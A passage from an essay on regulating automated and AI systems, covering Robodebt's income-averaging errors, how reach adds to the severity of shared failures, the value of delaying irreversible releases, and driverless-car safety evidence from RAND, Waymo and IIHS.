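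They also want a person involved before AI takes active control of equipment, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Operators should set limits on acceptable performance and switch back to ordinary automation or manual control when the AI falls outside them. Staff should practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, and maintain the skills to run the plant without it. Where possible, data should flow out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to the network.

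This advice would have helped in Ohio, where the company had neither a working check on its alarms nor operators who knew they should be reading the raw measurements themselves. Switching to a fallback helps only if somebody knows that the main system has failed. A simple test signal, sent through the alarm software every minute, would have told them. (If the signal fails to arrive, the screen turns red.)

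The main limit of the guidance is that each operator applies it only to its own site. A water company can test a vendor's model thoroughly and still not know that 200 other water companies run the same one. The agencies recommend asking vendors for a list of the software in their products, including AI models, but such a list doesn't show how many other customers depend on the same component. Someone with data from the whole sector would have to count them.

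### Robodebt

Errors can also share a cause without any physical connection, in which case they may not look like one event. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used its Robodebt scheme, which involved no machine learning, to find people it believed it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight, according to *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, an article from ACS, Australia's professional body for computing. If the two differed, the scheme raised a debt.

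The rule fails for anyone whose income is uneven. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her income for the year is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme therefore treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the scheme calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight and bills her for A$5,850 that she does not owe.

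Under the robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. ACS puts the number who received debt notices at 526,000. Some people borrowed money, used credit cards or drained their retirement savings to pay. The scheme cost the government A$565.2 million instead of raising about A$1.7 billion, according to Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*.

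A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry found that Robodebt had led to at least three known suicides and was confident there had been others, according to BBC's *Robodebt*. Refunds and a class action, which the government settled, were separate from the inquiry. They could return the money people had paid and compensate some for distress, but they could not undo the deaths.

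To an official grading the scheme in advance, each error would probably have looked like a compensable harm, because a wrong bill can be cancelled. For nearly everyone it was close to that. But if each wrong notice carries a small chance r of leading to something permanent, the chance that it happens to at least one of N people is

1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>

Suppose r, the chance that a wrong notice causes permanent harm, is one in 100,000. An office that sends 500 wrong notices then has a 0.5% chance of causing permanent harm, and one that sends 526,000 has a 99.5% chance. This value of r is invented, and the causes of a suicide are rarely simple. But the inquiry's count of three suicides is a minimum, and a scheme of this size could make permanent harm almost certain even if each wrong notice is very unlikely to cause it.

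Officials also missed the pattern in these deaths. According to Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*, each death may have prompted a review of that person's case, but none led to a review of the whole scheme. Checking the rule itself would have taken little work. If only one notice in five had been wrong, a random sample of 20 files would have had a 99% chance of including at least one mistake. An official who compared those files with the claimants' payslips could have found the fault before the government sent many notices.

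### Is one shared system easier to fix?

People who favour shared systems point out that a fault in one program needs only one repair, while faults in 1,000 programs need 1,000. They are right about some faults, and for those a shared system can be much safer. Suppose surgical software injures one patient in 100,000, and 1,000 hospitals each perform 1,000 operations a year. If they all use the same software, it injures ten patients a year, and a shared registry of the kind described earlier could reveal the fault within months. If each hospital had its own program, with its own fault that caused injuries at the same rate, there would still be ten injuries a year, but they would have no common cause for a registry to reveal.

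This works because the injuries come one at a time, so everyone else can learn from the early ones. It fails when one trigger, such as a bad update, sets off the fault everywhere in the same hour, before hospitals can warn each other.

It also depends on someone collecting the reports and being willing to act. The Australian government could have stopped income averaging with one decision but took more than four years to do so. The FAA acted faster after the ground stop, switching off the function involved on about 60 similar routers. This protected the network from a repeat, but the error had already done harm, most of it reversible.

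A patch that fixes one shared error can introduce another. Emergency patches often reach critical systems within hours, without a full round of tests, according to an executive quoted by The Business Times. Sending a patch to ten hospitals a day before the other 990 would catch many bad patches, but it would leave the 990 exposed for another day. The delay is usually worthwhile, because attackers were known to have used only 1,363 (about 1.4%) of the roughly 100,000 software vulnerabilities made public in 2026. The true share is probably higher, and nobody can be sure in advance which flaws attackers will choose, but companies could reserve rushed patches for flaws already under attack.

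A shared system is easier to fix when its errors occur at different times, somebody pools the reports, and the repair goes out in stages. A quick repair helps very little if the harm is irreversible and reaches everyone at once.

### Grading severity by reach

The B/S rule, which divides the benefit of a system by the cost of an error, may seem to make reach irrelevant. If a system serves 1,000 times as many people, the harm from a shared failure grows 1,000-fold, but so does the benefit, and the acceptable error rate stays the same. This holds only if each victim is no worse off because there are others. For a failure that hits N users at once, the limit on its probability is

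p < (N × B) / (N × S₁ + E)

where B is the benefit to each user, S₁ is the harm to each user when the failure is isolated, and E is the extra harm because everyone fails together.

Suppose a hospital gains $50,000 a year from a system, and an outage costs $5 million if neighbouring hospitals can take its patients but $50 million if they can't. For an isolated outage, the limit is one in 100 a year. For an outage shared by 1,000 hospitals, E is $45 billion and the limit is one in 1,000 a year. At a risk of one in 1,000, the hospitals in the first example would be well within the limit with separate systems but would only break even with a shared one.

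An error's reach therefore adds to its severity. Testing and reviewing each decision protects the individual, but different duties are needed to limit how far one mistake can spread.

| | Few people exposed to one fault | Many people exposed to one fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Usually reversible for each person** | A shop's chatbot: complaints and refunds | Debt notices from one rule: random checks before sending, power to pause the whole scheme |
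| **Often irreversible for each person** | Software for one surgical team: testing before release, a surgeon's check | A controller for a regional grid: all of these, plus staged updates and a fallback that does not use the same software |

A grade based on harm to a single person would miss the cases in the upper-right cell. Robodebt is one of them, and it would have received the same grade as the chatbot.

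Regulators would find a system's reach harder to measure than harm to one person, because reach changes after release. A model that one hospital tries this year may run in 1,000 hospitals three years later, with no change to the software that would prompt a new assessment. Rules could require vendors to report their number of users, and could move a system up a grade when that number passes a set figure. This would work for products with a known list of customers, but less well for a foundation model used in dozens of products from different companies, because each vendor knows only its own customers and the model's developer may not know which customers run hospitals.

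## When caution also costs lives

Tests, approval steps and staged updates all take time, and patients go without the system in the meantime. The delay saves lives if the system is dangerous, but if it works, people die who would have lived with it. Whether a delay is justified depends mostly on what anyone learns during it and on whether a release can be reversed.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on wilderness. They found that someone who expects to learn more should sometimes put off such a step even if it looks worthwhile today. The OECD calls this value of waiting "quasi-option value", meaning the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

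Suppose a health service is considering a diagnostic system that it would use for ten years. The system is equally likely to save 100 lives a year or to cause 80 deaths a year, and a one-year test would show which. If the service releases the system now and can never withdraw it, it would save an average of 10 lives a year, or 100 over ten years. If the service tests first, it saves nobody in the first year but then has an even chance of using a good system for nine years, for an average of 0.5 × 900 = 450 lives saved.

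If the service can withdraw a bad system after a year of use, releasing now saves an average of 10 lives in the first year plus the same 450, or 460 in total, so waiting is slightly worse.

| Expected lives saved over ten years | Release is permanent | Release can be withdrawn after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | 460 |
| Wait a year while a test shows whether the system is good | 450 | 450 |
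| Wait a year and learn nothing | 90 | 410 |

When release is permanent, even a weak test justifies a year's delay. If the test had a 5% chance of giving a clear answer and otherwise gave none, the expected value of waiting would still be 0.05 × 450 + 0.95 × 90 = 108 lives, compared with 100 for releasing now.

The right-hand column describes most medical AI, because a hospital can usually switch a program off. The left-hand column applies when a hospital has dismissed the staff who did the work before, or when a company has published a model for anyone to copy. Keeping the old method running for a year moves a release from the left column to the right, which in this example is worth 360 lives. The figure of 460 already includes a 50% chance of 80 deaths in the first year, which withdrawing the program cannot undo.

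*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* later found that the result holds more widely than most economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one year for benefits in another. Something similar may apply in medicine, where a patient with months to live gains nothing from a better system next year.

### Delay is irreversible too

The strongest objection to waiting is that the deaths a delayed system would have prevented are just as permanent as the deaths a bad system causes. If the diagnostic system is good, 100 people who would have lived with it die during the test year. Irreversible harm is possible whether the service waits or not, so irreversibility alone cannot settle the choice, and the case for waiting depends on what the service learns during the test.

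Waiting sometimes produces no new information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone built on the land. But some facts about AI appear only in use, such as how often tired doctors accept its mistakes, so a year in an approval queue does not reveal them. If waiting produces no information, releasing now is better in both columns of the table, 100 to 90 and 460 to 410.

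Cass Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* (2005) criticizes rules against taking any step that might cause serious harm. Such a rule would forbid both releasing an AI system and delaying it, because either could cost lives. In Sunstein's view, the rule seems to give guidance only because people attend to some of the risks and overlook others.

Critics of drug regulation have long claimed that regulators have a similar blind spot. When an approved product kills somebody, the victim has a name and a family who can sue, but nobody can identify the person a delayed product would have saved. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore, they argue, tend to delay too much. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, describes two ways a test of driverless cars can go wrong. It can pass cars that are no safer than human drivers, or fail cars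 that are safer. Kalra and Paddock suggest that the second mistake worries people less, although it too would lead to deaths.

Road safety officials have complained about this too. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from the association of American state road safety offices, contrasts the demand that driverless cars be "flawless" with the quiet acceptance of deaths that human drivers cause. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the federal road safety agency, publicly asked how many people would die while waiting for perfect cars.

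The claim that the FDA fears approvals above all fits medical AI less well, because the agency has authorised most AI devices without public evidence of a trial on patients. Companies also have the money and the motive to oppose delay, since they lose sales while their products wait.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers in 2013 were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

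Cars that sometimes kill people need many more miles to show that they do so less often than humans.

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
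| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The miles needed rise to 215 billion for cars that cause 5% fewer deaths than human drivers, but fall quickly for much safer cars. Two or fewer deaths in 580 million miles would be enough to show a rate below the human one, and cars that cause 80% fewer deaths would have an 87% chance of achieving that.

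Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove self-driving cars safe before release by test driving alone. They recommended adding simulation, tests of particular situations and pilot studies, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. They also warned that the death rate for human drivers, the benchmark for comparison, changes over time. In the United States it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

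### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

A year later, Kalra and David Groves estimated how many deaths such a wait would cause. They compared 500 possible futures, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

| | Release early | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first | 10% better than the average human driver | Almost perfect |
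| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| American lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in the near term in most of them.

The main assumption is that self-driving cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, so that the early cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. In Hanemann's terms, people learn by acting rather than by waiting. If developers could learn nearly as much from simulation and small test fleets, early sales would save fewer additional lives.

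The early scenario also requires knowing that the cars are 10% better than human drivers when sales begin. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that would take about 51 billion miles of driving. A regulator following RAND's advice would have to allow sales on weaker evidence, and might allow cars that are 10% worse than human drivers.

Allowing driverless cars that turn out to be worse than human drivers would cause relatively few deaths if the cars start in small numbers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and human drivers cause about 330 deaths over 1% of that distance. If driverless cars drove that 1% instead, cars that are 10% worse would add about 33 deaths a year, and cars that are 10% better would prevent about 33. These numbers are small compared with the hundreds of thousands of lives at stake later, and regulators could stop the expansion if the cars proved worse.

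Kalra did not recommend releasing cars as soon as they beat the average driver. A backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry, which might cost the most lives of all, so she thought the right point was probably somewhere between slightly better and nearly perfect. (Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a company that develops driverless vehicles. RAND says he had no influence on the research.)

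### What the Waymo data show

The best evidence from real use concerns the driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel in five American urban areas by June 2026. It estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. These are the company's own figures, calculated with a method from peer-reviewed papers by its researchers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles.

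The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made a separate comparison covering July 2021 to December 2024. The raw data were not directly comparable because companies had to report even tiny scrapes involving driverless cars, while human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. So in *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They judged 78% of the 736 incidents, across all companies, too minor to report.

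A study counted 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. The study is a preprint submitted to a journal, and it relies on Waymo for the number of miles.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Part of the gap between the two San Francisco figures may come from comparing the cars with different human drivers. IIHS used drivers across the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo adjusts its benchmark to the streets its cars use most, and crashes are more frequent in dense districts.

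Neither comparison establishes how the cars would do elsewhere. They did not use freeways during the IIHS study, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Nearly half of the cars' crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow.

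Nearly half of the cars in the 64 crashes were also empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbags inflated were also 82% less frequent. This suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference in injuries.

Waymo's record does not yet prove that its cars reduce deaths. At the national rate, American drivers would be involved in about three deaths over the same 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's test. Waymo says it has too few miles to report deaths separately. Those miles also come from many versions of its software, so they are weaker evidence about the newest one.

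Waymo gathered indirect evidence by simulating fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo was testing its own software, but Kalra and Paddock recommended this kind of evidence.

### Releasing in stages

Waymo built its record through a staged release. In Phoenix, its cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. The company added San Francisco, Los Angeles and then Austin, and kept to ordinary streets while it gained experience. Limits on place and speed reduce the harm of an early mistake, and a small fleet still produces information.

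A regulator who allows this needs a quick way to notice if the cars get worse. Waymo drove about 12 million miles a month between the end of 2024 and June 2026. Human drivers would have two or three crashes with serious injuries over that monthly distance, while the cars currently have about one every seven or eight months. If an update made the cars as dangerous as the average human driver, the regulator would probably see the change in serious injuries within two months, but it could take years to see it in deaths alone.

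But regulators cannot work out an incident rate from the federal reports, because companies do not have to say how many miles they drive. Of the companies running driverless cars, only Waymo publishes figures that allow a comparison. Some incidents also appear in more than one report, and Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 federal records described only 977 separate incidents. With the injury reports on the TruDi surgical system, too, regulators can count events but cannot work out a rate.

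Withdrawal also depends on honest reports. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise later settled with federal regulators over its failure to report the crash fully. Teoh and colleagues say this crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian were enough to shut down the two companies' programmes.

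Federal investigators opened a case in 2026 after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Waymo also suspended service in Atlanta when floods confused its cars, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Early release is easier to defend when a company can withdraw its cars from one city and keep running them elsewhere. A company that controls every car can do this within hours, but a maker that has sold its cars to the public would find it harder.

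### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

The arithmetic so far treats a death a system causes as no worse than a death it fails to prevent. Many people think causing a death is worse. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning. The driver may leave one other person to die to reach them, but may not run over somebody who is trapped on the road. On this view, a health service that releases a bad system does something worse than one that releases a good system too late.

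Philosophers who judge acts only by their consequences reject the distinction. James Rachels argued in 1975 that a man who watches a child drown in order to inherit money is as bad as one who drowns the child for the same reason. Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, another legal scholar, argued that the distinction makes little sense for governments in particular, because a government always chooses between policies, and doing nothing is one of them.

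The distinction can be given a number. Let *w* be how many times worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and treat the 100 in the first example as lives saved and the 80 as deaths caused. Releasing the system everywhere for the first year is then worth

(0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 80 × *w*) = 50 − 40*w*

This falls below zero once *w* exceeds 1.25. At *w* = 2, releasing now with the option to withdraw is worth 420, and testing first is worth 450. So if the test works, even a modest preference for not causing deaths favours testing first.

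Staged release makes the disagreement much less important. If the service starts with 5% of patients and that is enough to learn from, the first year is worth 0.5 lives at *w* = 1 and −1.5 at *w* = 2, but the total is about 450 in both cases. Even if the service can find out whether the system is good only by using it, starting with 5% of patients at *w* = 2 is worth about 450, compared with about 420 for releasing it everywhere at once.

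Delay may also sometimes be more than a failure to prevent a death. A regulator who forbids a system stops patients from using something they may want and companies from offering it. That is closer to blocking a rescue than to failing to carry one out, though the regulator has better reason to block it if nobody knows whether the rescuer is competent.

The distinction is hardest to set aside when the victims change. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and driverless cars would kill 40, of whom 10 would have lived under human drivers. The lower total does not resolve the complaint of those 10 people's families. One reply is that each resident's risk of dying fell when the cars were introduced, but this holds only if it fell for every group. If passengers became safer while pedestrians faced more danger, pedestrians would bear added risk so that passengers could be safer.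 Waymo's figures suggest that its cars are safer for pedestrians, with 7 crashes that injured them compared with the 93 it would have expected from human drivers.

### Safer than what?

Any claim that a system is safe enough to release needs a comparison. Waymo and IIHS both use the average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues say that a crash rate lower than humans' does not by itself make a car "safe", and that it is equally legitimate to compare the car with how well a person could drive.

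The choice of human benchmark matters most for systems that are only slightly better than people. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal American crashes. If all of those were removed and the miles stayed the same, the human rate would fall from 1.09 to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. This overstates the effect, because alcohol did not cause all of those crashes. On these figures, a car 20% better than the average driver, at 0.87, would be safer for someone who has been drinking but more dangerous for a careful, sober driver. The choice seems to matter less for Waymo. The company cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models.

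For a regulator, the most useful comparison is usually with what people would do without the system. Some robotaxi passengers would otherwise take a train, which is safer than a robotaxi or a human-driven car, and cheap rides may lead people to travel more. By IIHS's figures, crashes would rise only if robotaxis drove more than about three miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

In medicine the alternatives differ far more from place to place. Suppose a company offers software that diagnoses children with dangerous fevers and tells a nurse which drug to give. With the software, 9 of every 1,000 children die, 3 of them because of a wrong recommendation. The table uses invented numbers to compare this with three other kinds of care.

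| What the children would get otherwise | Deaths per 1,000 without the software | Effect of using the software instead |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor in a well-equipped hospital | 4 | 5 more deaths |
| A nurse following printed guidelines | 12 | 3 fewer deaths |
| Nothing | 20 | 11 fewer deaths |

The hospital should not replace its doctor with the software, however anyone weighs causing deaths against failing to prevent them. In a village with no care, the software saves 14 of every 1,000 children and kills 3. Using it there is justified unless causing a death is more than about 4.7 times as bad as failing to prevent one. A regulator who compared the software only with the best available care would reject it everywhere, and 11 more of every 1,000 children in the village would die.

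Some clinics without a doctor still have a nurse who provides care, and the software's advantage there is 3 lives, not 11. Printed guidelines cost very little, so a health service should try them before it accepts software as the only alternative to no care.

A clinic without a doctor also has nobody to catch the software's mistakes, so a hospital trial in which doctors reviewed each recommendation would make the software look safer than it would be in the village. The health service could instead give the software to a randomly chosen half of its clinics this year and to the rest a year later, and compare it with the care these children actually get. If the service cannot supply every clinic at once, the trial would delay access for hardly anyone.

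The right comparison can also change after release. If a village would get a doctor in three years, the software should then have to match the doctor, or at least help the doctor do better. But a health ministry might use the software as a reason not to send one. If the approval covered only clinics without a doctor and expired after three years, the ministry would have to justify the software again by comparing it with the care the ministry could provide by then.
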